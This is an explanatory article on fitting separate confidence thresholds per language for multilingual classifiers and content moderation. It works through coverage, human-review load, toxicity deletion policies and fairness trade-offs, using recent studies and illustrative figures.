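Prediction sets can have high coverage but be too large to be useful. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied conformal prediction to multiple-choice answers from two language models, Qwen and Jais. At 90% set coverage, Qwen's sets contained an average of 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. Jais's contained 86% and 89%, which is hardly better than picking 90% of the options at random. The Arabic and English questions came from different tests, so some of the difference between languages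 may be due to how hard the questions were.

The guarantee is also an average over everything in the labelled sample. Qwen's set coverage was only 78% on Arabic questions about surgery, although the average for Arabic was close to 90%. Similarly, a threshold that meets its target for Thai overall could miss it for very short Thai comments. A large forum could fit a separate threshold for each length band.

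The per-language version runs the three steps separately on each language's comments, so the guarantee applies within every language. *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) had already found uneven set coverage between language pairs and evened it out by calibrating each group separately.

### One threshold for many African languages

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, compared a pooled threshold with a separate one for each language. They tested both on sorting news articles in 16 languages into seven topics and on labelling tweets in 14 languages as positive, neutral or negative. Their classifiers used logistic regression on counts of words and character sequences. They trained the news classifiers on all 16 languages and the tweet classifiers on 12 of the 14, so none was trained on English alone.

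The results are averages over 30 random splits into calibration and test halves. With a target of 90%, the pooled threshold gave overall set coverage of 90.2% on news and 90.1% on tweets, but coverage varied widely between languages. The table shows five of the languages in the news task.

| Language | Set coverage, pooled threshold | Share sent to a person, own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
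| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |

The pooled threshold mostly reflects languages with many labelled examples and confident predictions, so it is too lenient where the classifier is weak. With separate thresholds, set coverage was between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language.

For Somali, the pooled threshold sent 9.5% of articles to a person, and 79.5% of the automatic labels were right. Out of 1,000 articles, that is 905 automatic labels with about 186 errors. Somali's own threshold leaves 571 automatic labels, of which 94.4% are right, so about 32 are errors. People therefore review 334 more articles to avoid about 154 errors, or about 2.2 extra reviews per error avoided. This is a better ratio than for Tamil in the decision-model study, where 200 extra reviews avoided 50 errors, or 4 per error.

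Separate thresholds can increase or decrease the amount of human review. The share of news articles sent to a person rose from 6.6% to 10.1%. The share of tweets fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.4%, because reviews moved from the languages the classifier handled well to those it handled badly.

Script would have been a poor guide here too. Somali uses the Latin alphabet and had the worst set coverage of any news language. Amharic and Tigrinya share a script, but under 5% of Amharic news articles needed review. For Amharic tweets, the figure was 84.7%. The tweets are much shorter than the articles, but classifying their sentiment was also harder than classifying news (average accuracy was 63%, against 88% on news), so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from length.

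### Languages missing from the training data

Vangala and Vangala left two tweet languages, Oromo and Tigrinya, out of training. The pooled threshold still allowed automatic labels for 9.3% of Oromo tweets and 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets. Only 33.8% of the Oromo labels and 37.6% of the Tigrinya labels were correct, about what random guessing among three labels would achieve. Oromo uses the Latin alphabet, so a rule based on script would lower the confidence scores for Tigrinya but not for Oromo.

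These results also reveal a weakness in Vangala and Vangala's guarantee that at most 10% of all inputs will get a wrong automatic label. Out of 1,000 Oromo tweets, the classifier labelled 93 and got about 62 wrong. That is 6.2% of all the tweets, so the pooled threshold met the guarantee in Oromo even though two-thirds of the automatic labels were wrong. In Tigrinya, about 10.5% of all tweets got a wrong automatic label. The smaller the share of inputs labelled automatically, the higher the error rate among those labels can be without breaking the guarantee. A forum that deletes comments should therefore measure selective error as well, since sending many other comments to a moderator doesn't help someone whose comment was wrongly deleted.

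Thresholds fitted on a few hundred tweets each in Oromo and Tigrinya sent 96.8% of Oromo tweets and 95.0% of Tigrinya tweets to a person. Sending them all would be simpler. The forum can keep a list of languages for which it has labelled data and send comments in any other language to a person. This requires a language identifier that includes Oromo among its languages.

### Labels for a separate threshold

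With 20 labels per language, set coverage averaged 90.4% across languages, but it varied between samples. The standard deviation was about 6 points with 20 labels, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200. In theory, about 7% of samples of 20 give a threshold whose true set coverage is below 80%. The share of news sent to a person was also higher with 20 labels (17.5%) than with the full calibration half (10.9%). Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 labels per language, fewer than the 200 to 500 suggested earlier for measuring overconfidence.

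The labelled text has to come from the traffic the system will handle. When Vangala and Vangala fitted thresholds on the official development set of tweets and applied them to the test set, set coverage fell to 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. Mixing the two sets and splitting them at random brought coverage back to 90% in all three. A forum can't include future comments in its sample, so it should keep labelling a few comments in each language and refit the thresholds when the results change.

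### Three policies for a toxicity classifier

A threshold for deleting comments has to balance the harm to writers whose acceptable comments are deleted against the harm to readers who see toxic ones. Lowering the toxicity scores in one language reduces wrongful deletions but lets more toxic comments through, unless a person reviews the comments with intermediate scores.

Suppose the forum gets 10,000 Thai comments a month and has no moderators who read Thai, so it publishes every comment it doesn't delete. A large labelled sample suggests these monthly counts (the numbers are invented):

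| Toxic score | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 160 | 40 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 150 | 150 |
| Below 0.90 | 190 | 9,310 |

With a neutral point of 0.5, a λ of 0.83 raises the raw threshold from 0.90 to about 0.98. The forum then no longer automatically deletes the 300 comments that score between those values, and can publish them or hire someone to review them.

| Policy | Harmless comments deleted | Toxic comments published | Reviews |
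|---|---|---|---|
| Leave scores alone | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| Dampen and publish | 40 | 340 | 0 |
| Dampen and review | 40 | 190 | 300 |

These figures are correct only if moderators never make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of the comments they review, the forum deletes 55 harmless comments and publishes 205 toxic ones.

The policies can be compared by assigning a penalty of 1 to each wrong deletion, 3 to each published toxic comment and 0.1 to each review. Leaving the scores alone then gives a total of 760, dampening and publishing gives 1,060, and dampening and reviewing gives 640. If the penalty for publishing a toxic comment is only 0.5, the totals are 285, 210 and 165. Dampening and reviewing has the lowest total in both cases, but without moderators the choice depends on which error the forum considers worse. When the penalty for a published toxic comment is 3, review stops being worthwhile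 once the penalty per review exceeds 0.5, half that of a wrong deletion.

The same losses give a rule for individual comments. If a comment has a probability p of being toxic, the expected loss is 1 − p for deleting it, 3p for publishing it and 0.1 for reviewing it. The rule that minimizes expected loss is to publish comments with p below 0.033, delete those with p above 0.9 and review the rest. This rule needs a calibrated probability. A Thai comment with a raw score of 0.94 but a true probability of 0.5 should go to a moderator, but it would be deleted if the rule were applied to the raw score.

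Different languages may need different corrections because toxic comments are more common in some than in others. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard model that compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then converts the comparison into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. Even if the comparison were perfect, a score of 0.9 would mean a 44% chance that a comment is harmful in a language where 8% of comments are, and a 69% chance where 20% are.

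Whether dampening helps also depends on which error the classifier usually makes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guard model that often flagged harmless text, apparently because of its script alone. A fix reduced these false alarms, but they were still the model's most common error. Lowering such a model's "harmful" scores in the affected scripts would mostly spare innocent users. In a language where the classifier misses most harmful comments and is usually right when it flags one, the same correction would mostly let more harmful comments through.

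### Equal error, equal coverage and equal waiting time

A forum might consider its system fair if automatic decisions are equally accurate in every language, if the system handles the same share of comments automatically in each language (equal coverage), or if people wait equally long for a decision. These goals conflict when the classifier is better in one language than another. Yao and colleagues found that coverage remained unequal when error rates were equal, and the results for Somali and Nigerian Pidgin news show what a forum would give up with each choice.

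If 1,000 articles arrive each day in each language, and each language has its own threshold set to the same 90% target, 429 Somali articles and fewer than 80 Pidgin articles need review each day. With one reviewer per language, each able to review 100 articles a day, the Pidgin reviewer finishes every day's articles while the Somali backlog grows by 329 a day. After ten days, a new Somali article would wait about a month for review. Keeping waiting times equal would require more than five times as much reviewing work in Somali as in Pidgin.

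The pooled threshold made coverage nearly equal by letting the classifier label 90.5% of Somali articles automatically, but about one in five of those labels was wrong. The forum could also equalize coverage by sending more Pidgin articles to human review until the classifier handled the same share of articles in both languages. That would add about 350 reviews a day without improving anything for Somali readers.

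Equal error seems the best default for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a comment or suspending an account, but only if the forum pays for the extra reviewers. Without them, equal error replaces wrong decisions with long delays, and hiding a harmless comment for a month has much the same effect as deleting it. For a help desk, where a misrouted complaint wastes a few minutes, equal waiting time may matter more.

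Making one shared threshold stricter doesn't always help the worse-served language. Vangala and Vangala cite Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), who showed that abstaining on uncertain inputs can widen the gaps between groups. This can happen when confidence separates right and wrong answers less well in one group. Suppose the classifier gives the same two levels of confidence to 100 English and 100 Thai comments:

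| | Right at low confidence | Right at high confidence | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 86% |
| Thai | 48 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 76% |

If the forum automates everything, Thai accuracy is 10 points lower than English accuracy. If it automates only the high-confidence answers, English rises to 95% and Thai falls to 70%, which widens the gap to 25 points. The forum has to measure accuracy separately for each language because the overall accuracy of automatic answers still rises, from 81% to 87%, even though Thai accuracy falls.

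An audit can also miss unfairness if it measures only one kind of error. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) studies detectors of hidden statistical marks in AI-written text. It fits a separate threshold for each language and a shared one for all languages, and bases its main results on the shared threshold because that matches how people would deploy a detector. Separate thresholds keep the false positive rate at or below the same limit in every language, so any remaining unfairness shows up in how much marked text the detector misses.

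A better classifier eases the conflict between these goals because it makes fewer errors at the same coverage. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted the guard model Llama Guard 3 to Taiwan by fine-tuning it on about 16,000 Taiwanese texts, 7% of them unsafe. Its F1 rose by 0.289, and its false-positive rate was 3.7 percentage points (95%) lower than that of the strongest competing model, which implies a rate of about 0.2% compared with 3.9%.

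The correct label for Chinese text sometimes depends on the place as well as the language, so no single threshold for "Chinese" can account for regional differences. The word 媳婦 commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. Chu and colleagues also note that a prompt about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore. If a forum measures its classifier on all Chinese comments together, the average result could be acceptable even if the classifier works badly for Taiwanese members.

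The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks because Chu and colleagues took their safe examples from texts that two automatic moderation services, Perspective and one from OpenAI, had given low scores. If both services missed a harmful text because of local slang, it would count as safe in both the training and test data. TWGuard could then miss similar texts without lowering its test score. A forum that adapts a classifier this way should also have people label a random sample of the low-scoring comments.
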